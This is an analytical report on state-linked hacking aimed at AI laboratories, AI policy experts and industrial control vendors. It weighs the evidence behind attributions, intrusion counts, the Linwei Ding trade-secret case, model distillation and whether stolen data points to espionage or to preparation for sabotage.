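A count of break-ins can't show what the intruders took or wanted. The Chinese government probably wants foreign AI technology, and some of these intruders may have been looking for it. UNC6508's search terms are much better evidence of motive than a count, even though they come from a single case.

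The announcement is also less precise than the blog post about MURKY PANDA. It says the password spraying "impacted" more than 340 American entities, whereas the blog post describes attacks "against" organisations that were mostly American. Many of the attempts presumably failed.

### Dragos's count of groups

Dragos and CrowdStrike measure different things. Dragos tracks 26 threat groups that target industrial organisations, 11 of which were active in 2025. Because Dragos counts groups rather than intrusions, a group that entered one network counts the same as a group that entered fifty. The count also includes groups, such as PYROXENE, that Dragos has not described as operating any equipment.

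Three of the groups, AZURITE, PYROXENE and SYLVANITE, were new to the list in 2025. SecurityWeek's *3 Threat Groups Started Targeting ICS/OT in 2025* treats 2025 as the year they began, but Dragos dates PYROXENE's activity to 2017. The number of new groups in a year depends partly on when analysts gather enough evidence to name them.

One intrusion can also involve two groups. Dragos watched SYLVANITE break into networks and pass the access to VOLTZITE, which then copied configuration files and alarm data from engineers' workstations. Both groups appear on the list, although an affected company would probably count this as one break-in.

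Dragos draws on the networks it monitors for customers, the incidents it helps to investigate, its security assessments and its own research. Its customers probably take security more seriously than most organisations, since they pay for help with it. Dragos found adequate monitoring of the industrial network in only 46 per cent of its assessments. Without that monitoring, it notes, investigators may be unable to work out what happened, because the commands sent to a controller leave no lasting record.

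Dragos also counted 119 ransomware groups in 2025, up 49 per cent from 80 the year before, and found that they affected 3,300 industrial organisations. Ransomware groups are mostly criminals who encrypt a victim's systems and demand payment, so these counts have little to do with state-linked hacking. More than two-thirds of the victims were manufacturers, and some may well have been industrial control vendors, but Dragos's summary gives no separate figure for them.

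Dragos thinks the true number of victims is far higher, because many organisations classify an attack on a Windows server as an ordinary IT incident even when the server runs a plant's supervisory software. Espionage could go uncounted in the same way, and is probably even easier to miss because spies don't demand a ransom.

### Uneven visibility

Suppose two states each carry out 100 intrusions in a year, and a security company detects 40 of the first state's and 10 of the second's. The company will correctly report that the first state was responsible for 80 per cent of the intrusions it detected. Anyone who takes this as the share of all intrusions will wrongly conclude that the first state was four times as active as the second.

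A company might detect one state's hackers more often than another's for several reasons. Most of its customers may be in countries that the state spies on. Its analysts may know the state's tools better after following them for years. Some hackers are also easier to notice. The worm that spread from Behpajooh to thousands of computers was always likely to attract attention, while an intruder who signs in with a contractor's password may look like the contractor. Criminals sometimes publicise their own attacks, which spies have no reason to do. Extortion groups named 572 technology organisations on their own websites in the year that CrowdStrike studied.

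The same reasoning applies to CrowdStrike's 58.5 per cent. If the company was twice as likely to detect a China-linked intrusion as one by another state, the true share would be about 41 per cent, and if it was half as likely, about 74 per cent. CrowdStrike hasn't published its detection rates and can't measure them directly, because it would need to know how many intrusions it missed.

Trends have the same problem. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers the year to June 2026, gives an overall rise in intrusions of about 4 per cent, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But for 2026, CrowdStrike began counting automated attacks as well as hands-on ones. Unless it recounted the previous year in the same way, hands-on intrusions may have fallen. The report gives a rise of 17 per cent for academic institutions, but some of that could come from the broader definition or from new university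 customers.

Intrusions the company detects can also be left out of the count, because an intrusion adds to a state's share only if analysts have attributed it. CrowdStrike tracks more than 290 named groups and over 150 clusters of activity that it doesn't yet have enough evidence to name. A state whose hackers reuse familiar tools will therefore tend to have a larger share than one whose hackers change tools often.

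CrowdStrike's animal names for hacking groups cover 15 states, including India, South Korea and Colombia, but not the United States or Israel. This doesn't show that those two countries don't hack anyone, because a large American security company presumably has few customers in Iran or in Chinese research institutes, where American hackers would be most likely to turn up.

Counts are more reliable when somebody can compare them with a different kind of record. CrowdStrike's observation that many North Koreans work at technology companies under false names fits a June 2025 Justice Department statement. According to TechInformed, the department said such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. Prosecutors work from seized computers and payment records rather than a security company's telemetry, so they are unlikely to share all of its blind spots, but they have no comparable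 record of successful spies.

### How analysts attribute an intrusion

Analysts usually attribute an intrusion by comparing it with earlier ones. They look for shared malware and infrastructure (the servers, domains and hacked devices that the intruders use), traces of a language, regular working hours, and targets that would interest a particular state, though any of these clues can mislead.

**Malware** is strong evidence if only one group has it, but analysts can seldom be sure of that. On 7 October 2026, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a theft of data from financial institutions without naming the hackers. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a China-linked group using the same tool. An analyst who relied on the tool alone would blame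 VAPOR PANDA for the theft too. That may be correct, but the shared tool isn't enough to prove it if other hackers can get ARTEX too.

**Infrastructure** can connect intrusions that use different malware. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the SugarGh0st emails. The address an intruder connects from is poor evidence of location, though, since UNC6508 signed in to its victims' accounts through American addresses. Infrastructure may also belong to a supplier. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), a joint advisory from ten agencies in seven countries, describes hackers "enabled by" the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group. The hackers used botnets, large networks of hacked devices, to reach victims in manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors. If such a company serves several teams,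 the same devices may appear in otherwise unrelated intrusions.

Language was the main clue in the SugarGh0st case. Cisco Talos suggested that Chinese speakers were using the malware, and Proofpoint found the same traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns. Such traces can come from whoever wrote or adapted a tool, who may not be the person using it. This is a particular problem with SugarGh0st because it is a version of Gh0st RAT, which hackers have copied and modified for years. Chinese is also widely spoken in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, and anyone who wants to mislead analysts can add a few Chinese words to a file.

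**Working hours** can suggest a time zone. IBM found that the operators in its decoys worked on weekdays between 8:00 and 18:00 China Standard Time (UTC+8). Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines, Western Australia and part of Siberia keep the same time. Neighbouring time zones fit nearly as well, because the same hours are 9:00 to 19:00 in Seoul and Pyongyang and 7:00 to 17:00 in Hanoi and Bangkok. Operators working night shifts in Europe could also produce this pattern.

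The hours were still useful to IBM because other evidence had already narrowed the field. The operators used Mustang Panda's backdoor against Indian officials, which made Western Australia an unlikely origin. A longer record would be more informative because it might show which public holidays the operators take.

The **choice of targets** is the easiest clue to explain to the public and to overvalue. Many governments would like to know what the United States plans to do about AI exports. Lynne Parker told Reuters that the allegation of Chinese involvement in the TA419 emails made sense because China and the United States are competing over AI. The allegation is plausible, but she was judging the motive and had no separate evidence of who sent the emails.

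TA419's targets are more informative as a group. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that TA419's web domains also imitated the office of Japan's defence minister and an association that handles relations between Japan and Taiwan. Fewer governments would care about all of these subjects than about American AI policy alone.

Weak clues can add up to a strong case if they are independent. For example, say two suspects are equally likely at first. The malware is four times as likely to appear if the first suspect is responsible, and the servers are three times as likely. If the clues are independent, the odds become 12 to 1 in favour of the first suspect, a probability of about 92 per cent. But if whoever sells the malware also rents out the servers, anyone with one probably has the other. The servers would then add almost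 nothing, and the odds would stay near 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Reports commonly list several clues without explaining how far they depend on each other.

### Proofpoint on SugarGh0st and TA419

Proofpoint was much more cautious about SugarGh0st in 2024 than about TA419 in 2026. It reported the language evidence on SugarGh0st but said it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. It couldn't attribute the emails with high confidence to "a specific state objective".

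By contrast, Proofpoint calls TA419 "China-aligned" in its headline without qualification. AsiaOne, which carried the Reuters story, lists three grounds for the attribution: malware types, infrastructure, and targets that match Chinese intelligence priorities. Proofpoint had also traced the group's activity for more than a year, which gave it many more emails and domains to compare.

The firmer attribution is probably justified, but the public can't easily check it. The campaign against AI policy experts used a fake sign-in page that installed nothing, so the malware evidence presumably comes from TA419's other campaigns. That evidence supports the attribution of the emails to AI policy experts only if Proofpoint was right to assign them to the same group. Shared servers or domains would be the obvious way to link the emails to those campaigns.

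Even so, "China-aligned" is a weaker claim than the one Proofpoint makes about TA415, which it identifies as the contractor Chengdu 404. Kovacs adds that the company has ties to i-Soon, another private contractor. A claim that names a company is easier to test because other investigators can look into its premises, staff and business partners.

### Official denials

The Chinese government regularly denies such accusations. After CrowdStrike's June report, its embassy in Washington told Reuters that China "opposes hacking activities" and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity", according to TechInformed. The embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters about TA419. When members of Congress accused China of impersonating John Moolenaar in 2025, China said that cyber attribution is unreliable and called the accusations groundless, according to SecureWorld.

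A general denial is very weak evidence either way, because a government would deny spying whether or not it was responsible. The embassy's point about attribution has some merit, as the clues above show, but it would be more persuasive if the embassy addressed a particular case, for example by explaining who else might have used TA419's servers.

### Chinese accusations against the United States

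In December 2024, China's national emergency response centre, CNCERT, accused American intelligence agencies of two intrusions. CyberScoop reports that one victim was "a certain advanced material design and research unit" and the other a large company in "smart energy and digital information". CNCERT didn't name either victim.

According to CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025), intruders exploited a flaw in the materials institute's document management system on 19 August 2024 and stole an administrator's password, which they used to log in two days later. They then got into the server that distributed software updates inside the institute. Global Times (2025) reports that they used that server to install Trojans on more than 270 machines and took trade secrets. Employees could have done little to prevent this, because the malware came through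 the institute's own update service.

The intruders broke into the energy company earlier, in May 2023, through a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server. The South China Morning Post reports that they put backdoors on the company's server. If the company makes software for power grids, this would be an alleged American intrusion into an industrial control vendor, but the description is too vague to tell whether it does.

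CNCERT followed its first notice with more detailed reports in January 2025. The dates, the route into the network and the number of infected machines make a break-in more believable. None of these details points to the United States, since hackers from many countries exploit flaws in mail servers and document systems. To test the attribution, analysts elsewhere would need malware or server records to compare with their own.

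The US State Department had not acknowledged the allegations when SC Media published *China accuses US of cyberespionage against tech firms*. Its silence doesn't help show whether the allegations are true, and neither would a denial, because governments rarely discuss their own espionage.

China had made similar accusations before. In 2022, it blamed an office of the National Security Agency for hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which specialises in aerospace and marine technology. Times Higher Education reports that students and staff had received phishing emails about "research" and "assessment". In its first statement, the university said there had been no massive leak of data. Chinascope's *Chinese Report Reveals US Intelligence Cyberattacks on Chinese Defense Contractors* describes later claims that American agencies had sought military research from universities,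 institutes and defence companies.

These accusations are plausible in general, since the United States has large intelligence agencies and the press has long attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. But that doesn't show that Americans broke into the materials institute. Similarly, China's interest in AI doesn't show that it sent a particular email to an AI policy expert.

CyberScoop points out that CNCERT published its first notice while American officials were publicly blaming China for a major attack on telecommunications companies. The timing suggests a political motive, but it is weaker evidence about whether the accusation was true, since a government may publish a true accusation at a convenient moment.

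### Headlines that go too far

Greig's article on TA419, in The Record, misidentifies the victims in its headline, which mentions "AI firms", and in its first sentence, which says that government-backed groups allegedly targeted AI companies. Neither of the two reports it covers involves AI companies. Greig writes further down that TA419 emailed AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms. The second report concerns Chinese hackers who mainly targeted Asian governments. "Government-backed" is also a stronger claim than "China-aligned", the term Proofpoint used.

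Somebody most likely shortened "AI experts" to "AI firms". Because of the mistake, a security officer at a think tank might read the headline and assume the warning was for somebody else.

News reports described the SugarGh0st hackers differently. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) called them "Chinese-speaking", which is close to what the evidence supported. Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024) went slightly further and called them "a likely Chinese threat actor". Axios was less careful about scale and wrote, based on an email to fewer than ten people, that AI operators had become "prime targets".

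Chinese state media also drop qualifications. In its notice, CNCERT called the attacks "suspected" American operations, but CGTN described them as attacks "by the United States". CGTN also reported that both attacks hit a single "major Chinese technology enterprise", although CNCERT had described two victims.

Reporters can also supply evidence that a security company can't or won't. Proofpoint declined to name anyone TA419 had emailed, but Reuters found Alex Engler, who confirmed that he had received an invitation in Parker's name. He thought it "felt slightly, nebulously off" and checked with others in the field. His account is evidence, independent of Proofpoint, that the emails existed, but it doesn't identify the sender.

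### Reasons to publish and reasons to stay silent

Security companies publish partly to attract customers. CrowdStrike's blog post about Chinese espionage ends by offering a free trial, and a claim that China is stealing AI is likely to get more attention than a table of percentages. Companies also have reason to be accurate, because rivals examine the same malware and would readily point out a mistake. This scrutiny is more likely to catch errors in technical findings than in claims about motive, which are much harder to disprove.

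The same companies often have good reasons to keep quiet. A customer may not want anyone to know about a break-in. Hackers can also learn from a published clue what gave them away, and they may replace the tool or server that analysts were using to follow them. A company with offices or customers in the accused country might hesitate to name its government, and one that sells to its own government might prefer not to expose that government's hackers. It is very hard for outsiders to tell how often this happens, because they don't see the reports that companies decide not to publish.

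Governments publish to warn potential victims and to put pressure on rivals, and one document can do both. The FBI's October advisory recommends specific defences and includes a downloadable list of technical traces organisations can search for. Ten agencies' backing also makes it harder for China to dismiss as an American complaint. Governments may stay silent to protect an informant, keep watching an intruder, or avoid disrupting negotiations.

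Victims worry about their reputation and about lawsuits from customers whose data they lost. Industrial control vendors have a further reason to delay disclosure, because other hackers may exploit a flaw in their equipment if they announce it before they have a fix. But delay can also harm their customers. In several cases, Dragos told vendors about flaws that hackers were already using and then waited more than 90 days for a public warning, while attacks continued at other sites.

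## What the stolen information is worth to a state

Security companies often infer why hackers chose a target from the information it holds. This can mislead, because the hackers may never have looked for that information, let alone taken it. UNC6508's search terms show that the group looked for email about AI, but nobody has published a message that it copied.

### What AI laboratories and experts hold

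| Material | How a state could use it | Public evidence from state-linked intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished methods | Train better models with the same number of chips | UNC6508 searched email for AI, among other subjects; no confirmed theft |
| Model weights | Run a leading model without its developer's restrictions | None; outsiders infer the interest |
| Credentials | Enter more accounts and networks | UNC6508 took passwords; TA419 tried to |
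| Contacts | Choose the next targets and write to them convincingly | UNC6508's search list included professionals' addresses |
| Early knowledge of export controls and military use | Prepare for a decision before it takes effect | TA419's choice of targets suggests that it wanted this; no confirmed theft |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they are the most expensive part of it to reproduce. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) notes that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while using such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would pay only to use the model, and at that price $78 million would have bought at least 15 trillion tokens of output.

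A state that stole a model's weights could run the model on its own computers, where the developer couldn't monitor it, and retrain it to comply with dangerous requests. But the developer would soon release a better model, which would make the stolen copy less valuable. Its value also depends on how far ahead it is of the best open-weight models.

Methods may keep their value for longer. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

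By one estimate, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress cuts the computing needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A state that stole a full year's progress could, in principle, get the same results from roughly a third of the chips, which would be very useful to a country that can't buy as many as it wants.

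A state that steals a method still needs chips, data and good engineers, and its own laboratories may already have made the same discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks using about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of better methods. This supports the claim that methods can make up for a shortage of chips, but it also suggests that Chinese laboratories depend less on stolen methods than outsiders might assume.

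Laboratories may also hold discoveries that their models helped make. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A state that obtained those findings might be able to read encrypted messages it had collected years earlier. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to steal the findings.

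Credentials and contacts are mostly useful for getting something else. Whitsell and colleagues found that UNC6508's backdoor could report the password of the server's database, and a captured login eventually gave UNC6508 access to a whole university's email. A mailbox also shows who trusts whom and how people write to each other, which would help an intruder imitate them.

### Whether a state has stolen a leading model

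Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state-linked intrusion took the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. RAND's 2024 study mentions one irreversible leak of such a model, or arguably two, citing reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. There is no sign that state hackers were behind either leak.

This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A victim may not notice a theft either, because copying a file leaves the original in place. But the weights of a leading model already took up terabytes in 2024, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than the theft of a few documents.

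RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or breaking into the building with weapons. With the experts' help, they estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. They then described five security levels, each meant to withstand one of these classes. The experts disagreed much more about what state hackers could do than about weaker attackers, so the upper levels are based on less certain judgements.

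Later assessments have mostly placed the laboratories below the security levels meant to withstand state hackers. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing level 2 or reaching level 3, and that a few might have begun on level 4. Faisal describes a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A company at that level should keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says both were below level 3.

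Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic conceded the main point in an August risk report. The company described state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer was secure against them. This shows that a theft would be feasible, not that one has occurred.

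Methods are probably even harder to protect than weights, because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025. The experts considered informants and careless staff highly feasible sources for every class of attacker, even the weakest. Some said a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

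### Insiders and the Linwei Ding case

In one of the best-documented thefts of AI secrets from a leading developer, the thief was an employee and did not have to break in. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account and continued for about a year.

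Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would help someone train models but did not contain a finished one, so they were closer to what RAND calls methods than to weights.

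In 2023 Ding founded a company called Zhisuan in China. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and wrote that he planned to help China become internationally competitive in computing power.

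In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a heavier penalty because prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved this, but upheld the trade secret convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

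Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

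On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

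The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities in October. China Money Network's account of the sanctions still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, although the judge had overturned those convictions two months earlier. The case is good evidence that an employee can take valuable AI secrets to China, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government asked for or received them.

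For a state, an insider has several advantages over a hacker. Ding had a legitimate account and presumably knew which files mattered, and he could have explained them to other engineers. ITG27's operators took every recent office document they could find. But a state can't count on finding a willing employee at the right laboratory, and the police can arrest an insider who stays in the country. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that Google detected the copying and reported it. Hackers who work from Russia or China face much less risk of arrest.

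### Learning from a model's answers

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without entering the rival's network. In distillation, the developer sends the model many questions, records the answers and uses them to train its own model. The new model can pick up some of the original's abilities, although the developer never sees the original's weights.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation to copy leading American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies accused six companies of copying from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's report on the advisory.

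eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) notes that China had already rejected a similar accusation from the White House in April. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The technique is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

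In the same story, an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has an interest in treating China's progress as copied, and people close to the developers have an interest in playing that down. Neither view is backed by a measurement, such as how well the same Chinese models perform when trained without answers from American models.

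US agencies accused companies based in China of extracting frontier AI capabilities, although the headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, refers only to "China". A company might distil a model simply to compete with its domestic rivals. The judge in Ding's case made much the same distinction between a Chinese business and the Chinese government.

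Distillation reduces the value of stealing weights, because a state's companies can get part of the benefit through an ordinary account. But it works only on models that a developer lets outsiders use, and the model's answers won't reveal how the developer prepared its training data or how its chips communicate. A state that wanted those details, or an unreleased model, would still need an insider or a break-in.

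### What policy experts know

A government that wants to know what the United States plans to do about AI might learn more from a policy expert than from a laboratory. It could not learn those plans through distillation or from an engineer like Ding. Jones (2026), in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*, says TA419's emails were meant to gain insight into American strategy and regulation.

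Much of what these experts know about the technology is already public, but their mailboxes may hold unpublished material, such as draft rules sent for comment or a frank account of which proposals have support. A government that learned a few weeks early about new limits on chip exports could buy chips before the limits took effect, or change its position in trade talks. It might also change its own military plans if it learned early how the American military planned to use a model.

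The experts' contacts could be worth as much as their opinions. Some have worked in government and may go back, and many know officials who would open an email from them. TA419 had to imitate well-known people to be convincing. With a real expert's account, it could have joined that person's existing email conversations with colleagues.

This is a lot to infer from emails to fewer than ten people, and nobody has confirmed that TA419 read any of their mail. IBM X-Force's warning about the hydropower lure applies here too, because anyone who wanted an AI policy expert to reply would write about AI policy, whatever information they were after. The emails also took little effort to send, so the hackers might have sent them even if they expected to learn almost nothing. The attempt is therefore poor evidence of how highly they valued these people.

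The choice of recipients is more informative than the lures. Other cases make an interest in policy more plausible. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TA415's emails to trade specialists were probably meant to gather intelligence. According to Kovacs, Proofpoint found the emails' timing "particularly noteworthy" because US-China relations were changing. UNC6508's search terms also covered geopolitical and military strategy.

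If the attributions are right, these cases together are good evidence that China-linked hackers collect information about American policy. They don't show that anyone values AI policy experts more than engineers. The three groups may work for different customers, so the cases may not be part of a single plan.

### What control vendors hold

| Material | How a state could use it | Public evidence |
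|---|---|---|
| Source code | Look for flaws that many customers share | None; prosecutors don't say whether the files taken from Siemens included code |
| Customers' network designs | Plan an attack on a particular site | Intruders took project files from Telvent |
| Maintenance access | Enter customers' systems as a trusted supplier | Attackers in Poland tried a username associated with an installer |
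| Update channels | Infect many customers through software they trust | Havex's operators replaced installers on vendors' websites |

Source code may be less important than it sounds, because a state can buy a controller and have its engineers take it apart and test it for as long as they like. Triton's makers, for example, may never have entered Schneider Electric's network. The code would still save a good deal of work, because mistakes are easier to find in source code than in the finished product.

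An attacker cannot buy the design of a customer's control system. Two power companies may use the same controller but connect it to different equipment and give it different settings. An attacker who has studied only the controller might know how to send a command to a circuit breaker but not which breaker supplies a hospital. The vendor or integrator may have that information for dozens of customers, which makes it a more efficient target than any single customer.

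An intruder with maintenance access or control of an update channel can change customers' systems as well as read about them. A maintenance account is more precise, because the intruder can choose which customer to enter. An infected update goes to everyone who installs it, including customers the intruder has no interest in, and one of them may discover it.

### Espionage or preparation for sabotage

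Volt Typhoon, a China-linked group, has broken into American power and water utilities and other infrastructure. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI said the group had been inside some networks for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure during a major crisis or conflict. China denies involvement. Dragos, which tracks an overlapping group as VOLTZITE, also interprets the group's work inside utilities as preparation for disruption.

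The group mostly uses programs that administrators already have. Paul Hastings says this is a wider habit among China-linked hackers in American infrastructure, who do it to avoid detection. The practice also makes the hackers' purpose harder to establish, because there may be no specialised malware for analysts to examine.

IBM X-Force reached a different conclusion about ITG27's campaign in India. It says information about hydropower projects could be valuable to an intelligence service, and that the evidence supports espionage more directly than preparation for disruption. The two companies' findings are compatible because they studied different groups. Dragos had evidence from operators' networks, while IBM had emails to Indian officials and two decoys.

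Several observations would help to distinguish the two purposes:

- Contracts, electricity prices and drafts of an agreement are useful to a negotiator. Alarm limits and the settings of protective relays are mostly useful to someone who wants to run the equipment or make it fail.
- A government ministry has many secrets. A small town's water utility has few, so a long intrusion there is harder to explain as espionage.
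- Spies need only to read. An intruder who sends a test command to a controller or alters its program is probably preparing to interfere with it.
- Data-wiping software left ready for use would be strong evidence of planned sabotage, since running it would also end the intruder's own access.

The length of an intrusion is less helpful for telling whether a group is preparing an attack or spying. Volt Typhoon's five years of access may suggest preparation for an attack, but UNC6508 was in a medical university's systems for more than two years, and its known activity there was espionage.

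By these standards, Dragos has the better evidence for preparation. The alarm data that VOLTZITE copied, for example, may show which conditions would force a plant to shut down. ITG27's theft of ordinary office documents fits IBM's interpretation, although there may have been no engineering files to take.

Stolen files may not show why a state wanted them, because many have both civilian and military uses. Suppose an intruder copies the project file for a substation, which lists its breakers, relay settings and controller addresses. A state-owned manufacturer could use the file to copy the design or to offer the same customer a cheaper one. Engineers could use it to look for weaknesses in similar equipment at home. Military planners could use it to work out which breakers to open, and which settings to change first so that the protection system wouldn't respond.

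The intruder may not know which of these the file is for. Whoever requested it may have asked for everything about a country's grid and left others to decide how to use it, and a government can change its mind years after the theft. Substation equipment often stays in service for decades, so an old design may still be accurate. Intruders can also repurpose their access to a network, as PYROXENE's data-wiping attacks on Israeli targets suggest.

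Utilities have to remove an intruder whether the aim is to spy or to prepare an attack. The difference matters more to governments, which generally tolerate some spying by their rivals but may treat preparations to cut off electricity as a military threat. If they confuse the two, they could respond to espionage as though it were the first step towards war, or dismiss a real threat as routine spying.
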